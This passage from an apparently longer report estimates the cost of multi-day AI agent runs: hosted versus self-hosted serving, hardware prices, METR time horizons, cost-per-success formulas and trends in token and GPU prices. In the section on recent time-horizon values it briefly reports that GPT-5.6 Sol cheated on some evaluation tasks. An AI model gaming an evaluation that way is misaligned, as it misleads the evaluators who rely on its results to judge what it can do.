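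Openzeka used prompts of only 128 tokens, so these costs leave out nearly all the reading. The SGLang guide gives a reading speed of 1,947 tokens per second per chip for K3 on GB200s when handling few requests. At that rate, eight chips would need about 70 minutes to read the reference run's 64.8 million uncached input tokens, which adds roughly $100 per agent. With that included, the total per agent drops below the hosted price of $505 at between 32 and 64 agents. Longer contexts would slow the writing too, so the break-even point is probably higher.

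A group that needs dozens of agents can pay about as much per agent as a customer of a hosted service, while someone who needs only one pays around ten times more. One person who can divide a task among 50 agents gets the same saving as 50 people sharing a server with one agent each. Strangers could pool their money to rent a server, but everyone except the person running it would then depend on a provider again.

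### Benchmarks with agent traffic

Tests with short prompts do not show how well a server runs agents that reread long histories. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built for SemiAnalysis that replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with their original timing. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 input tokens and produced 413 output tokens. A server with eight B300 chips handled 384 sessions of that model at once, and 91% of the input was already stored in the chips' memory.

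In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, each chip processed 7,855 tokens per second, counting both tokens read and tokens written, when each user received 30 output tokens per second. That total fell to 4,051 at 100 output tokens per second for each user, and to 2,027 at 200. Faster agents cost more per token because fewer of them can share a chip.

The session in baarse's logs, in which the agent mostly reread cached text, resembles this traffic more than the reference run does. At 4,051 tokens per second, the session's 3.31 billion tokens would take 227 chip-hours and cost about $2,470 at $10.85 per chip-hour, compared with $782 at K3.1 Pro's hosted prices. If agents slowed to 30 tokens per second, the private cost would fall to about $1,270, still above the hosted price.

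SemiAnalysis assumes much lower chip costs, from $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those rates, serving the session would cost $514 to $682, less than the hosted price. A provider with cheap hardware could therefore profit on a session that costs a private renter three times as much, even when the renter keeps the server full. For agents that mostly reread cached text, sharing a rented machine may never bring the cost down to the hosted price.

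Older chips run K3 much less efficiently. At 52 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 5,944 tokens per second for a B300 and 70 for an H200. The cost per million tokens is $0.11 on the B300 and $4.85 on the H200. Some of this gap could close, since Quilici and colleagues note that neither Nvidia nor the developers of the serving software vLLM have focused on tuning K3 for the older generation. For now, an actor with H200s can run K3 privately but can support far fewer agents than one with the same number of B300s.

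Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets a required quality of service and counts how many agents a system can support at that level. Its benchmark replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system misses its targets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 output tokens per second, with limits of 10, 5 and 3 seconds on the wait for the first token. In the first results, from June 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips performed much better than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Full racks also served more agents per megawatt than single servers. Changes to the serving software affected the results significantly, so a cost estimate based on one month's benchmark can soon be out of date.

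### Buying the hardware

The memory formula also shows which models fit on hardware an actor might own. The table assumes 4 bits per parameter for every model except K3.1 Pro, for which it uses K3's measured size. Electricity costs assume a price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and hardware drawing full power for 72 hours.

| Hardware | Memory | A model that fits | Approximate price | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
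| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | Qwen3.8 27B (14 GB) | $2,000 | $6 |
| One RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 96 GB | gpt-oss-120b (60 GB) | $8,500 | $6 |
| Four RTX PRO 6000 cards | 384 GB | MiniMax M3 (216 GB) | $34,000 | $26 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | Kimi K2.6 (500 GB) | $320,000 | $110 |
| Server with eight B300s | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,560 GB) | $500,000 | $150 |

The card prices are from 2025 and exclude the rest of the computer. A shortage of memory chips has since raised them. The H100 figure uses Zhang's $40,000 per chip, and the B300 figure is an assumed round number.

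On these figures, buying the B300 server would cost the same as renting it after about eight months of continuous use, or roughly 80 reference runs. If the server stayed busy for four years, 72 hours of its time would cost about $1,180, including electricity. But the buyer needs half a million dollars before the first run starts, so a count of actors has to use that figure for those who can neither borrow the money nor resell the machine afterwards.

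Electricity accounts for about an eighth of the four-year cost of the B300 server. For a gaming card in constant use, the share is about 60%, because the card costs so little per hour. Someone who already owns the card pays only for electricity. Others can rent one, and GPUTable's lowest rate for an RTX 5090 was $0.138 an hour, or about $10 for three days.

Owning a machine that runs K3 is cheaper if most of the weights sit in the server's ordinary memory, but this memory is much slower. K3 uses 104 billion parameters, or at least 52 gigabytes of data, for each token. At an assumed bandwidth of 500 gigabytes per second, the server could write no more than 10 tokens per second. Over 72 hours, that would be at most about a tenth of the reference run's output, which might be enough for an agent that spends most of its time waiting.

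### How far a gaming card lags behind the frontier

A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 can move about 1.8 terabytes per second. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the card can generate at most 133 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, but a single card can come close to the reference run's pace. Almost anyone can afford a multi-day run at this level, and the main constraint is what the model can do.

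In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier (*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*). If that delay still holds, models that run on one gaming card will match the leading closed models of July 2026 between January and July 2027.

The estimate is based on benchmarks, and Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, which would make the practical delay longer. More recent evidence shows that small models are still improving but not how long the lag is. Quilici and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Qwen3.8 27B far outperformed Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's flagship open model. But Nemotron was well behind the best open-weight models, scoring 56.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on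 command-line tasks, compared with 88.3 for Moonshot AI's K3.

The ability to complete multi-day runs may reach gaming cards later than the ability to answer short benchmark questions. The model's weights and context have to share the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, which limits how much of its own history the agent can keep in context. A small drop in reliability at each step also matters more over thousands of steps.

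## Allowing for failed runs and longer tasks

The reference run costs about $505 through a provider and about $6,250 on a rented server, whether or not the agent finishes its task. Forecasting the cost of a finished task also requires an estimate of the chance of success, which depends mostly on the model and the length of the task.

### Running time and task length

Evaluators usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, which can differ a lot from how long the agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, a 72-hour run would cover 288 hours of human work, or about seven 40-hour weeks. An agent that spends most of its time waiting would cover much less.

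A long run can also consist of many short tasks. METR counts work as one task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, can be a single long task.

The examples below assume that the reference run attempts a single task that would take a skilled person 48 hours, or six working days. This is a separate assumption, since a 72-hour run could attempt a shorter or longer task.

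### How METR estimates time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent built on it completes half the time. METR first pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

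log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(L)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *L* is the length of the task, and *a* and *b* are constants for that model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *L* at which *p* is one half.

The specialists have little prior knowledge of the projects, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that 29% of the 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026 had no valid human time, and METR used an expert's value instead. They also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

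Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few long tasks, one or two results can change a strong model's estimate a lot. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

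### Recent values

The estimates for 2026 models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours counting those runs as failures, 71 hours excluding them and over 270 hours counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of these three estimates robust.

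*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The new set eases the shortage of long tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

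| Model | 50% time horizon | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR, January 2026 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No robust value | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring | Metavert |
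| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | Not given | Faisal |

All of these are closed models. METR has also measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. As of May 2026, the newest of these was still Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. Testing open-weight models takes extra work because METR has to find a host that serves the model correctly and keeps no data from METR's private tasks.

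Forecasting private runs therefore requires inferring the horizon of the best downloadable model. The worked example uses *T* = 16 hours, which is the horizon of a model just under five months behind the frontier if the frontier is at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

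### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An actor who keeps trying until one works always pays for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start again. The expected number of attempts *N* therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

which gives *N* = 1/*p*. The cost per success is *c*/*p*.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula for *p*. If a task is a long chain of steps, and failing any step fails the whole task, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays, with the time horizon as the half-life:

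p = 2^(−L/T)

Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A 48-hour task is three half-lives long for a model with a 16-hour horizon, so one attempt in eight succeeds. A success therefore costs, on average, eight times as much as a single run, which comes to $4,040 for the hosted reference run and $50,000 for a private run on eight rented B300s.

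| Time horizon | Chance of success | Runs per success | Hosted cost | Private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.6% | 64 | $32,320 | $400,000 |
| 16 hours | 12.5% | 8 | $4,040 | $50,000 |
| 32 hours | 35% | 2.8 | $1,430 | $17,700 |
| 64 hours | 59% | 1.7 | $850 | $10,500 |

Doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours would cut the hosted cost to just over a third, whereas halving the price of tokens would only halve it. The formula also magnifies errors in the horizon. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 applied to the 16-hour figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from 7 hours, with 120 expected runs, to 37 hours, with 2.5.

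Longer tasks fail more often and cost more per attempt. A 96-hour task would succeed once in 64 attempts, an eighth as often as the 48-hour task, and each attempt would probably cost twice as much, so each success would cost 16 times as much.

These figures are averages. An actor who can pay for exactly eight runs has a 66% chance of at least one success. To have a 90% chance, the actor must be able to pay for 18 runs, which cost $9,090 at the hosted price, more than twice the average cost.

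### Whether the failure rate is constant

Some controlled tests support a constant failure rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length, with 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay, which a constant failure rate produces, fit best in 28 of them. In the other eight, performance followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. For a task beyond such a cliff, the formula would greatly underestimate the cost of success.

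METR's data suggest that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. At a constant rate, a model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and the logistic curves fitted to the same data imply that they do better on long ones.

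One way to allow for this is to add an exponent to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(L/T)^κ)

The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when κ is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded from these estimates in February 2026 that the rate probably falls.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, and rates both as chess players are rated. If the ratings are proportional to *T* and *L*, the agent wins with probability *T*/(*T* + *L*). METR's logistic curve gives the same probability for a model whose 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon.

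| Task length, with a 16-hour horizon | Runs per success, constant rate | Runs per success, κ = 0.7 | Runs per success, T/(T + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 48 hours | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 96 hours | 64 | 11 | 7 |
| 160 hours | 1,024 | 32 | 11 |

With the gentler curves, the hosted cost per success for the 48-hour task falls from $4,040 to between $2,000 and $2,300. The choice of curve has little effect on the cost of tasks near the horizon, but it changes the cost of tasks ten times longer by a factor of almost a hundred.

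Zhao mainly argues that none of these curves can show whether an agent becomes more reliable during a run. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of tasks have a half-life of 8 hours and the other half 80 hours. Agents would complete 56% of 16-hour tasks and 34% of 48-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to the 56% would predict 18% for the 48-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall because most successes at 48 hours come from the easier kind of task.

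To separate the two explanations, Zhao compared how often one run of a task succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. This comparison shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. None of the main analyses gave evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that it rises, as it would if errors compounded. But the same pattern would appear if difficulty for agents grew faster than human working time. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had measured or estimated the human times.

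The average cost over many tasks follows the gentler curves under either explanation. The explanation matters more when deciding whether to keep paying for a run in progress, because 36 hours without failure is a good sign only if the failure rate falls during the run or the task is easy.

### Retrying the same task

The formula *c*/*p* assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the attempt before it, but a model often gets the same result every time it tries a particular task. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to figures from Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases across METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

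In the extreme case, a model with a one-in-eight success rate would always complete one task in eight and never complete the others. An actor with many acceptable targets could try each once and would still pay for eight runs per success on average. But an actor with one particular target would either succeed for $505 or fail however much they spent, so a larger budget would help them less than the formula suggests.

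### Stopping failed runs early

A failed run need not cost as much as a successful one. If an actor can recognise failures after a fraction *f* of the run, the cost per success is

c × (1 + f × (1/p − 1))

With *p* = 1/8, stopping each failed run halfway through reduces the cost from 8 runs to 4.5, or $2,270. If the failure rate is constant and the actor notices every failure immediately, the cost is about 3.4 runs, or $1,700.

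Saving progress helps more. Suppose the actor can divide the 48-hour task into three 16-hour stages, check each one, and repeat only a stage that fails. Each stage succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average, and the whole task costs as much as two full runs, or $1,010. With six stages, the cost falls to that of 1.4 runs, or about $714. If a full run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, dividing the task into *n* equal stages changes the cost per success from *c*/*p* to *c*/*p*^(1/*n*).

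These savings require a reliable test at the end of each stage, and an early mistake that passes the test can still ruin the final result. In practice, failures may also be more expensive than successes. Bai and colleagues' agents used more tokens on the problems that no agent solved.

### Checking the result

Some tasks can be checked automatically, for example by whether a program runs or crashes, but others need a person to judge the result. If each check costs *v*, the cost per success becomes (*c* + *v*)/*p*. Five hours of a specialist's time at $120 an hour would add $600 to every attempt and raise the hosted cost per success from $4,040 to $8,840. More than half of the new total is labour, which does not get cheaper when token prices fall.

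Checks also miss some failures. Of 80 runs with a one-in-eight success rate, about 10 succeed and 70 fail. A check that accepts every success and catches 90% of failures would approve 17 results, 7 of them wrong.

Agents also seem to do worse on work that is hard to check. METR reports that they perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic tests. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal notes, however, that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's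 own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to compare benchmark horizons with performance on the companies' own research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

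If a model's horizon fell from 16 hours to 1.6 on a hard-to-check task, a constant failure rate would imply over a billion attempts per success at the 48-hour task, while the formula *T*/(*T* + *L*) would imply 31. Neither number is very useful for a forecast, because there is little evidence on tasks 30 times longer than a model's horizon. It is safer to treat such tasks as beyond the model until its horizon on similar work is known.

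### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

The calculations so far hold the cost of a run fixed as the horizon grows. But horizons may be growing partly because models use more computation on each task. If so, models that can finish longer tasks would also cost more to run. Ord examined this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025.

Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. To estimate this, Ord used a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the amount spent per task. METR's total spending is a poor guide to hourly cost, because METR often keeps running a model well after its performance has levelled off.

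On each curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the model's hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of what each model could do, they rose to $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the prices of an older model, o1.

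A 2026 reanalysis on the forum LessWrong used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated the cost of each successful run from the number of tokens and divided that by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the median ratio was roughly 3%, with no upward trend from older to newer models.

The two methods include the costs of different tasks. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, so succeeding at a four-hour task raises the horizon even if the horizon stays below two hours. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for the four-hour task by the shorter horizon. For GPT-5, reaching a horizon of one to two hours required a budget of more than $10 per task, although the median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. By the reanalysis's estimate, Ord's method overstated typical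 hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

The 3% figure leaves out failed runs, and agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failed runs made little difference for most models but raised the median for several reasoning models. The reanalysis also assumed that half of all tokens were input and half output, with no cache discount. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, that assumption would put the reference run at $4,044, eight times its actual cost. It gave estimates close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks, but the trend is probably more reliable than the level.

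The reanalysis also tested the trend by capping spending at between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost and counting any run over the cap as a failure. The 50% horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. This is better evidence against Ord's conclusion than the 3% figure, because expensive successes could not contribute to the growth. Ord's numbers are still a useful guide to how much money an actor may need to have available to get the most out of a model, even if most successful runs cost far less.

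The reference run falls between the two accounts. Paying a person $120 an hour for 48 hours would cost $5,760. One hosted run costs 9% of that, but each success costs 70% of it, because the task is three times longer than the assumed horizon and most attempts fail. On rented hardware, each success costs almost nine times the human cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's related argument that recent progress depends on models producing longer outputs, which users pay for every time. Epoch AI agreed that these costs can be significant at first but doubted that they persist. Ord had compared only models that were the best available at release, and later models can often match them with fewer parameters or fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimated that fixed-capability cost, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance, therefore falls by a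 factor of very roughly five to ten a year, though benchmarks may overstate how well small models do in practice.

Both positions can be right, because Ord was describing the frontier cost, which is the cost of running the most capable model at a given date. An actor who wants to complete one particular 48-hour task can wait for the price to fall, but one who has to keep up with improving defences would have to pay the frontier cost.

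## Projecting the cost forward

The hosted reference run costs about $505 in late 2026. Forecasting its cost in 2027 or 2028 requires a yearly rate of change, and published estimates of that rate range from almost no fall to a 900-fold fall. The estimates differ mainly because some track the price of a token, others the lowest cost of reaching a given test score, and others the cost of using the best model available.

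### Chips, algorithms and margins

The price of a given result falls when chips do more calculation per dollar, when better models and software need less calculation, and when providers accept thinner profit margins. These effects multiply. If, in one year, better chips cut the price by a factor of 1.4, better models and software by 3, and thinner margins by 1.2, the price falls about fivefold.

A forecast should treat the causes of falling prices separately because they can't all continue for equally long. Providers' margins, for example, can shrink only until providers sell at cost. An actor who runs a model on its own hardware doesn't pay a provider's margin, so cuts to that margin don't make its runs cheaper.

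### The cost of a fixed test score

The most detailed estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper revised in March 2026. They collected the lowest token prices that Artificial Analysis listed for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave the cost of running a whole benchmark on a given model at a given date. They then fitted the equation

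log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where *s* is the share of questions the model gets right and *t* is the date in years. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, β₂ is about −1.67, so the cost falls each year by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3.

The main results leave out any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one. AIME is a set of competition maths problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for models to fix.

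| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | All | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6 times | 2.2 to 9.6 | 35 |
| AIME | All | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| AIME | Open-weight | 4.7 times | 1.9 to 11.3 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. When they included models that were poor value, the fall was slower, at 3.8-fold on GPQA-Diamond and 7.0-fold on AIME. The faster rates therefore apply to actors who keep switching to the cheapest adequate model.

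SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to a multi-day run, but its result is the least certain. Its interval starts at 0.7, so costs may have risen. Cached tokens make up a large part of the cost on this benchmark, but Gundlach and colleagues had no history of cached prices and used current ones throughout. Cached prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues also excluded some price increases from the data because these mostly occurred when cheap hosts stopped serving old models. That is reasonable while prices are generally falling, but the same rule could hide a real rise.

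### Separating the three parts

Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the price trend for open-weight models to measure technical progress, and removed hardware gains to isolate progress in algorithms. They attributed the faster fall in closed-model prices to competition. Dividing their result for all models by their result for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of competition's effect.

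| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) |
| Margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) |

The estimated gain from algorithms is about 3 times a year on both benchmarks. The estimates for margins differ, and the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap so much that the effect of competition could be close to zero.

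The chip figure has no error range. It is based on the cost of a fixed amount of calculation falling by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate behind it is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. That reduces cost by only 23%, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic part to about 3.6, a small change compared with the width of the intervals. Pilz and colleagues' doubling time of two years implies a factor of 1.4.

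The cost of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. One explanation is that a capability gets cheaper quickly when it is new and more slowly later. If so, assuming a constant rate of decline would overestimate the cost of today's best capabilities next year and underestimate it several years out. However, these figures are for different capabilities over the same period and do not track any one capability as it ages.

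### Why an earlier estimate ran from 9 to 900

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a given benchmark falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The rate also varied widely across Gundlach and colleagues' bands.

Epoch AI also tracked the price per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of completing the benchmark. Newer models often reason at length before they answer. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, its cost per answer is only 50% lower.

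Gundlach and colleagues give two other reasons their estimate is lower. Epoch AI's data began in 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and included almost ten times fewer models per benchmark. With few models, one cheap release can determine the whole trend.

Extrapolating from short periods can also produce extreme yearly rates. On AIME, Gundlach and colleagues found that $0.10 bought about the same score as $1.00 had three months earlier. If that pace continued for a year, the cost would fall 10,000-fold, but the yearly trend they fitted to the same benchmark is 11.7-fold. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a fall in cost of 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months. The yearly fall could therefore be anywhere from 4.6-fold (10 times in 18 months) to 10,000-fold (100 times in 6 months).

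### List prices by tier

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted providers' prices per million input tokens from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted an exponential trend to each. Du did not adjust the prices for model quality.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Yearly fall | Records | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9 times | 23 | 19% |
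| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6 times | 25 | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2 times | 12 | 3% |

The flagship trend explains so little of the variation that it is hardly a trend. New flagship models launch at high prices, which offset the falling prices of older ones.

These rates are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' mainly because the models in each tier keep improving. An economy model from 2026 may cost half as much as one from 2025 and also do far more. Grouping models by price also understates the fall, because a model whose price drops far enough can move to a cheaper tier. However, Du did not apply the price limits strictly. The mid-tier curve starts at $61, far above the tier's $5 limit. Du's main example for the tier begins with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025, so the price fell by a factor of 3.7 a year within one company's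 products.

The trend may also be less steady than an exponential curve. Du found a break in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek started a price war. Du's index of quality per dollar quadrupled during 2024, then rose only 3.5% in 2025. The index uses a rough quality score capped at 100, so it may miss progress among the strongest models.

Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to software and model design, and a slightly negative share to chips. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the calculation 18-fold. But Du's figure for technology is a residual, what is left after subtracting the measured inputs, so it can also include thinner margins. Margins clearly matter in some cases, such as when DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens while OpenAI charged $15 for o1.

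### The cost of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. The best models became larger and reasoned for longer. If token prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the cost of the best score still rises tenfold. The estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

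Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast. The effect was smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster than scores adjusted for cost.

A factor of 3 to 18 would be too high for the reference run, which fixes the number of tokens. For a single agent at a fixed speed, the frontier cost can rise only if the price per token rises or each call reads more text. Du's flagship tier, which shows almost no trend, is a better guide to the price per token. The factor of 3 to 18 matters when an actor can spend more by running many agents at once, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem.

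### Rising rents

The trends above mostly describe 2024 and 2025, and chip rents have risen since then. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. Analysts had expected rents to fall because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. Instead, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

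The rent fell steadily until October 2025. The midpoint of the price range in SemiAnalysis' records was $3.05 in the first half of 2023, which implies a fall of about 21% a year. By March 2026, the rent had risen enough to reverse about half of the total fall.

Prices have stayed high since. The mid-October transaction rate of $2.74 from EconoTimes is higher still, although it covers a different mix of contracts. IntuitionLabs compared providers' price lists in October and found that Runpod had raised its H100 rate from $3.29 to $3.99 since August, and Amazon had raised its rate for prepaid blocks of time from $5.19 to $5.97. Rents for newer chips have risen too. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, cites one index in which the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, and another that rose only modestly.

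For a private run, this increase in server rates can cancel out the savings from a year or more of hardware progress. Kimi K3 needs four H100 servers, which would have cost $3,917 for 72 hours at the October 2025 contract rate and cost $6,313 at the October 2026 transaction rate.

Advertised prices can lag behind such changes. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of short-term rentals usually hold their price constant for months while the share of chips rented varies, then change the price abruptly. An actor may therefore find no chips available even though the listed price has barely moved.

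### The memory shortage

Memory prices are one cause of the rise. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier, and those for LPDDR5, a low-power type, about four times.

Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new installations because they no longer expected to earn enough from them, which left fewer chips to rent.

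The shortage affects hardware buyers even more directly. It also raises the cost of keeping most of K3 in ordinary server memory, which would otherwise be one of the cheaper ways to own a machine that runs it.

### Demand and supply

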